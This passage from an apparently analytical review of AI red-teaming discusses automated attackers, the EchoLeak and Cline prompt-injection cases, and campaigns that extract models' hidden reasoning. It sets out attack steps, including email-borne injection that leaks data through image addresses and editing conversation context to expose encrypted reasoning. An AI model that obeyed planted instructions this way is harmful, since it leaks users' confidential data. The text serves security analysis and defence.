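The averages in the last row combine types of harm with opposite patterns. The most specific instructions worked best for psychological harm, but for physical harm and threats to people's autonomy, success fell as the instructions became more specific, perhaps because the targets have the strongest safeguards against the best-known dangers.

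The finding about levels of detail is the best supported, since the researchers varied them directly. Examples and definitions came with the original five texts, so any other difference between those texts could explain the effect attributed to them. Feffer and colleagues also conclude that the choice of harm affects results nearly as much as the choice of target, but that comparison is imprecise because it covers three harms and five targets.

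More importantly, the experiment involved no people. The researchers suggest that a definition of harm may have lowered success by making the attacker model more likely to refuse, but a paid tester wouldn't react that way. Examples might also affect people differently, since they could copy the examples and stop thinking of anything else. The experiment is good evidence that teams using automated attackers should publish their instructions with their results. Publishing instructions is also sensible for human teams, but the support for that comes mainly from experience such as Anthropic's.

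### People and automated attackers

Human testers can notice failures that nobody asked them to look for. Ahmad and colleagues report that outside testers caught GPT-4o unintentionally imitating the user's voice. Other testers found that the image generator DALL-E would produce sexual pictures if the prompt described innocent things that look similar. An automated attacker usually starts with a goal and a way to score it, so it would have missed the voice imitation unless someone had already thought of it.

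The human advantage is less obvious within a fixed task. GPT-Red beat human competitors by 84% to 13% in a copy of one prompt injection competition. It also arrived at the most successful strategy in the arena, which was to fake the target's private reasoning. But people were already using that strategy in the spring of 2025, and the model GPT-Red started from may have been trained on descriptions of it, so it's hard to say how much either side would have found without the other.

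Cost comparisons depend on what gets counted. Anthropic paid most of its crowdworkers less than $2 per attack. Prize money came to about $3 per success in the agent competition and $5 in the arena, but those figures are low because most participants earned nothing and the organisers' salaries and computing bills are excluded. Automated attacks can cost very little once the attacking model has been trained, though almost nobody could train one on the scale of GPT-Red.

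Automated attacks can cover many more requests than human testers can. Anthropic's bounty used ten questions, while Franco (2026) ran an automated campaign with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A panel of judges confirmed 1,620 harmful answers from Claude Opus 4.8 and 702 from Claude Fable 5. If each answer came from a different request, the attacks succeeded on about 21% and 9% of requests. The attacker usually needed only one or two revisions, with no human expert involved.

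Franco concludes that even the best models remain "reliably breakable". That is fair for harmful requests in general, and it is consistent with FAR.AI's failure to find a low-effort universal jailbreak for Fable 5. A model can withstand attempts to unlock a whole dangerous subject with a single method and still answer hundreds of scattered requests that it should refuse.

Developers combine the two approaches, with people finding new kinds of failure and software generating variations and repeating them after each update. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes testing the new model with both jailbreaks from earlier tests and new automated attacks. Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, up from 96.23%. To test whether Astra's training generalises, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak set from an attacker it had excluded from that training.

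## What has been reported from deployed systems

Since 2023, security researchers have found prompt injections in commercial products, and since early 2026 the largest AI companies have described attempts to copy their models through ordinary customer accounts. These reports cover real products and, in the copying cases, real attackers, which experiments can only imitate. But the company that reports a case usually decides how much of the evidence outsiders may see.

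### From Bing Chat to EchoLeak

*Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" and demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat soon after its launch. The researchers hid instructions in a web page of their own. When someone talked to the chatbot with the page open, it followed the hidden text and tried to get personal details from the user. The researchers attacked only their own test sessions. Bing Chat could not read a user's email or files at that time, so the attack depended on persuading the user to reveal information.

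Later assistants could read both. In June 2025 the company Aim Security published EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's emails, documents and chats. The attacker only had to know an employee's address and send one email. The employee didn't have to open it or click on anything. The attack went as follows:

1. The email contained instructions worded as if for its human recipient. Microsoft's injection detector let them through.
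2. Later, the employee asked Copilot a question on a related subject. Copilot searched for relevant material and retrieved the attacker's email along with internal documents.
3. The model followed the instructions and put confidential information from the documents into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser tried to load the image, which sent the address, and the information in it, to the attacker.

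Microsoft had safeguards against the last two steps, but Aim found a gap in each. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, and the browser loaded images only from approved addresses.

The planted text could reach whatever Copilot retrieved for that employee, which might include emails, stored files, Teams chats and the earlier conversation with Copilot. It couldn't reach documents the employee wasn't allowed to read. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Aim reported it privately in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said no customers were affected.

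In EchoLeak, Copilot leaked data by displaying a picture, without sending an email or sharing a file. Few testers would think of displaying a picture as an action, so a list of an agent's harmful actions drawn up before a test could miss it. A system such as CaMeL, which tracks where data came from, might have stopped the leak, but only if its policies also covered image addresses.

### An injected bug report

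EchoLeak had no known victims, but a case from February 2026 affected thousands of computers. The developers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, used an AI agent to sort bug reports on GitHub, which anyone could submit. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that text in a report's title could make the agent run commands, and that an attacker could then steal the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline.

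Khan published his findings on 9 February, and Cline's developers removed the vulnerable agent. Eight days later, somebody used a publishing credential that was still valid to release an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. The altered version installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on the computers of people who updated. People downloaded it about 4,000 times in the roughly eight hours it was available. According to Khan, another person had found his test of the weakness and used it against Cline.

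OpenClaw is not malware, so the damage was small, but the intruder could have used the same access to install something much worse. Cline's customers never used the vulnerable agent themselves, so a threat model that covered only the product they installed would have missed the attack.

Criminals try such attacks too. Anthropic's September report on abuse of its models, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), lists prompt injection of OpenClaw and of LiteLLM (software that passes requests to different models) among the methods of opportunistic hackers. The report identifies no victims and gives no numbers for these injections, so it doesn't show how well they work.

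### Anthropic's first account of copying

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of extracting Claude's capabilities by training their own models on its outputs. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

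Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that control large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with requests from unrelated customers. A typical copying request told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which looked harmless on its own. It became suspicious only when hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on it.

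MiniMax and Moonshot concentrated on coding and tool use. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, using it as a reward model for reinforcement learning. It also asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours.

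### The campaigns of summer 2026

Anthropic's September report covers seven Chinese companies and much larger numbers. It gives totals for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from these totals, and the first two assume that the activity lasted all three months:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
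| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals are a poor basis for ranking because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. However, Anthropic may have picked DeepSeek's busiest fortnight.

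Together the five companies account for about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February figure. The copying probably grew, but Anthropic also improved its detection in the meantime, and nobody outside the company can separate the two effects.

The exchanges also served several purposes, so they can't all be counted as training data. Alibaba's requests included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning, and Alibaba trained its Qwen models on the results. It also used Claude for its engineering and research. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own models' work. Anthropic says Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges for training.

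The practice exposed the customers' secrets to a foreign company. One Moonshot user, who Anthropic thinks is likely affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data on one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. A DeepSeek user's requests contained working passwords for a Russian government database. Red teams that build replicas in a laboratory write their own queries, so they would have no reason to look for this kind of harm.

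One company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different technique for getting at its hidden reasoning. Claude and its safeguards rejected the vast majority, but a few succeeded, and the company used those techniques in a larger campaign. Such testing makes an average success rate misleading. If 12 of the 12,000 techniques had worked, the rate would have been 0.1%, but every request in the later campaign could use one of the 12.

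The two remaining companies relied on middlemen. SenseTime bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had collected them from users of other apps and services. MiniMax, according to Anthropic, set up its own reseller behind a shell company. Limiting each customer's queries would not stop a company from buying conversations that thousands of real customers had already had.

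### OpenAI's account

OpenAI reported on 30 September 2026 that it had stopped a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. According to a news agency report in the Tribune, *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, the activity began on 1 July at a low volume. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests with the same extraction pattern. OpenAI then found related prompts from a group of more than 15,000 users and shut down the whole campaign by 28 July.

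OpenAI says that the operators manipulated its models into reproducing encrypted reasoning. They never broke the encryption itself. In one method, they took encrypted reasoning from one conversation and had a model in another conversation write it out. Panfilov and colleagues had independently discovered weaknesses of this kind. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of using a similar method on Claude.

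These numbers are much smaller than Anthropic's, but they count something different, namely requests that fit one extraction pattern, mostly over two days. They also count attempts, and Tom's Hardware points out that OpenAI didn't say how many succeeded, which models the operators targeted or how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

Activity per account was low in two of the three cases. The 16,000 requests come to at most four per user. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day, which is less than an enthusiastic amateur sends. Alibaba's campaign was more conspicuous because it sent roughly 850 requests per account per day at its peak. A provider that only looked for heavy users might have caught Alibaba and missed the other two.

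### The joint advisory

On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The White House had made a similar accusation in April, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports, but the advisory named companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to the agencies, these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

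The agencies make stronger claims than Anthropic and OpenAI about how much the copying matters. They call distillation the core of the accused companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also dispute DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million, arguing that it omits the cost of the data obtained from American models.

Some details in the advisory are hard to accept as written. It says that DeepSeek copied several models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and the advisory itself dates R1 to early 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but the period would still be wrong. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot copied. OpenAI gives away that model's weights, so training on its outputs would not amount to stealing a secret. These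 mistakes don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to treat the advisory's lists as precise.

### How strong is the attribution?

The best-supported claim is that somebody extracted outputs on a large scale. Anthropic and OpenAI, which are competitors, describe similar methods, and outside researchers confirmed that some of these methods worked. Both companies can also see the requests themselves, so they are unlikely to be wrong that there were millions of them.

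Outsiders have a harder time checking who sent the requests. In February, Anthropic described the kinds of evidence behind its "high confidence" about the senders. It had matched internet addresses, technical details of the requests and shared infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the activity with the company's published product plans.

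These would be good reasons if the underlying records support them, but Anthropic did not publish the records. OpenAI disclosed even less. It was unsure whether all the operators belonged to one group, and attributed only a "core cluster" to individuals associated with Moonshot. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. Attributing the cluster to these individuals is also a weaker claim than saying that Moonshot ordered the campaign.

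A company has legitimate reasons to keep such records secret, since future attackers could learn from them how it detects campaigns, and they may contain other customers' data. But the accusers also have something to gain, because the companies they name are their competitors. Anthropic also uses the February cases to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported. An independent auditor could settle much of the doubt by examining the records without publishing them.

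Shared resellers are another source of error in attribution. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba's traffic moved to a second pool, and some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Linking an account network to one company therefore doesn't prove that the company sent every request through it. Anthropic says it works to attribute activity to specific organisations, but doesn't estimate how often its attributions are wrong.

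The case is somewhat stronger because there is more than one accuser. Just Security reports that OpenAI told the US House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. The agencies' advisory adds less support than an independent finding would, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities. The entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the models and skills copied, but not how the agencies know, so some of the advisory may repeat what the companies told them.

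The accounts also differ on which Claude model was involved. The advisory claims that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, whereas Anthropic's description of Moonshot's activity mentions Opus and not Fable. The two accounts may describe different campaigns.

Moonshot denied in July that Kimi K3 was the product of distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was not ready to say then whether Moonshot had also copied OpenAI's models. Moonshot's denial came before the September reports, so it doesn't answer their details, and it concerns how Moonshot made K3, not whether its staff sent the requests. But it does conflict with the advisory, which states outright that Claude's outputs went into K3. Panfilov and colleagues found that K3's reasoning resembles Claude's, which gives the accusation some independent support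 but doesn't prove it. The Stack reports that the same research also implicated Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

### How much the copying explains

Even if every accusation is true, the copied outputs may have improved the companies' models only a little. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, examined the February figures. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter and were probably the work of a small team.

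He takes the other two campaigns more seriously. If each exchange had 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected about 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning used about 20 billion, so that much data would be enough to make a real difference to the later stages of training.

Lambert nevertheless doubts that distillation was crucial, for two main reasons. Outputs from a better model sometimes make a student worse, so using them well is a research problem. And the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts, which a company can't buy from Anthropic. Lambert credits the Chinese companies with excellent reinforcement learning of their own.

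The September figures weaken the first part of his argument. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks are about 80 times the number he dismissed. At his estimate of tokens per exchange, they would contain 120 to 300 billion tokens, though some of the exchanges were customers' requests that DeepSeek passed on.

His point about reinforcement learning is stronger, but copied outputs can help there too. Javaheri and colleagues got their best results by combining copied outputs with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers, and a grader is useful throughout reinforcement learning. Copying seems likely to have saved these companies time and money, but it is much less certain that they couldn't have built competitive models without it.

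The agencies base their claim that distillation is the "critical core" of the accused companies' work on the scale of the campaigns. The claim needs stronger evidence, because a company can make an enormous number of requests and gain little from them. Only the accused companies could measure the gain, by training the same model without the copied data.

Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu (Z.ai) set out to copy the hacking skills of leading American models. By Anthropic's account, Zhipu first tried Claude Fable, gave up because of its cyber safeguards, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model, which its staff considered less protected. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that a US government centre judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks. One would expect this if the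 copying worked, but Zhipu could also have got there mainly through its own training. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* says that Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

The episode is better evidence about safeguards. Blocking a dangerous subject protected Fable, as Javaheri and colleagues would expect, but Zhipu could switch to a model with weaker protection. A provider's defence of its newest model is therefore less useful if its older models, or a competitor's, can teach the same skills.

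### What the providers changed

Both companies banned accounts and tightened their checks on new customers. OpenAI closed the route that let someone with another user's encrypted reasoning recover its contents, and added checks that can withhold an answer if it seems to expose hidden reasoning. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI had yet to extend the same protection to its models on partners' services.

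Anthropic's service sends Claude's reasoning to the customer's software in encrypted blocks, and the software returns them with each new message so that Claude can continue its work. Attackers found that they could get Claude to print a block's contents by editing the earlier conversation around it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the service now returns an error unless a block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. On several recent models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it.

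This is a stronger kind of defence than training Claude to keep a secret, because software does the checking and clever prompts don't work on it. The check on edited conversations applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on four other models, including Claude Opus 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most abuse there. However, it reports that the copiers use credentials stolen from real companies, and many of those will belong to older accounts.

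The burden falls partly on honest developers, who may have to rewrite products that shorten long conversations or change the available tools halfway through. They can instead have the service discard the affected reasoning, but Claude then works without it and may use many more tokens.

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes a less visible countermeasure that the agencies recommend. A provider could subtly alter its responses to suspected copiers, limit how deeply the model reasons for them, or move them to a weaker model without telling them. This may not work for long, because in experiments, mild changes to a teacher's text hardly mattered once the student had gone through reinforcement learning. According to the advisory, the companies doing the copying already check the quality of the responses they collect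 to detect such changes. A customer wrongly suspected of copying would also get worse answers without knowing why.

All of these measures depend on recognising the copiers. The agencies list signs such as accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately, and groups of accounts that act in coordination. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reports that the agencies also want companies to share what they find, because the campaigns used several providers and resellers.

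### The 90 to 99% estimate

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced that its new safeguards had reduced the amount of reasoning that copiers extracted from Claude. A Reuters report in The Straits Times quotes the company as saying that the number of extracted tokens is now "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

Anthropic credits restrictions on moving reasoning between conversations and accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks extraction attempts, and bans or limits on persistent offenders. It says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began. Since 24 September it has also charged for some blocked requests, which makes it more expensive to try thousands of techniques.

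Anthropic itself measured the 90 to 99% reduction in attacks, on its own platform. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that no independent audit has confirmed the figure, and that it doesn't show whether those copying Claude have moved to other providers. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that the company doesn't know how long the defences will withstand new techniques.

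A more basic problem is that Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that copiers used to take 100 billion tokens a month and Anthropic detected all of them. If copiers now take 2 billion that Anthropic detects and 8 billion by a new method that it doesn't, the measured fall is 98% but the real one is 90%. New safeguards push attackers towards methods that nobody has noticed yet, so the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. It is still encouraging, because a measured fall this large would be surprising if the safeguards did nothing.

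A large reduction in exchanges may also leave enough to be useful for distillation. If a campaign the size of Alibaba's shrank by 90 to 99%, 1.5 million to 15 million exchanges would remain. In its February report, Anthropic treated a campaign of 3.4 million exchanges as serious, and its researchers found that distillation can bring large gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

The classifier wrongly flags less than 0.1% of cases, according to Anthropic. If that is a rate per request, a service with 10 million honest requests a day could block up to 10,000 of them by mistake, and under the new policy it might charge for some. The affected customers may object, but this seems tolerable for protecting an expensive model.

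### What a case report can prove

EchoLeak showed that an email could defeat several safeguards, one after another, in a finished product, Microsoft's Copilot. A simulated office could not have shown this, because the attack depended on details of Microsoft's software that a simulation would have left out. The Cline case went further, because someone other than the researcher exploited the weakness and the attack affected strangers' computers. One well-documented case of each failure is enough to show that it happens outside laboratories.

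A company can't use the same cases to estimate how often to expect such an attack. Suppose attackers send a million injections to one assistant and 20 to another, and ten succeed against each. The success rates are 0.001% and 50%, but if one success against each becomes public, the two products have identical public records. The number of public cases also depends on how many researchers are looking, so a popular product that people have examined closely may have a long list of known flaws, while an obscure one that nobody has tested has none.

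Reports of no harm have a similar weakness. Microsoft said that EchoLeak affected no customers, which is plausible because the attack required an unusual chain of steps. But the statement covers only what Microsoft could detect, and a successful attack would have looked to the employee like an ordinary answer with a picture in it.

The extraction reports contain large counts, but only of detected activity. To turn these into a rate, a reader would need to know how many attempts the provider missed, how many of the detected ones succeeded and how many innocent customers it counted by mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI could use their own logs to find out how many detected attempts succeeded. They could estimate how many they missed by having a red team run a copying campaign of known size against the live service and seeing how much of it their detectors find.
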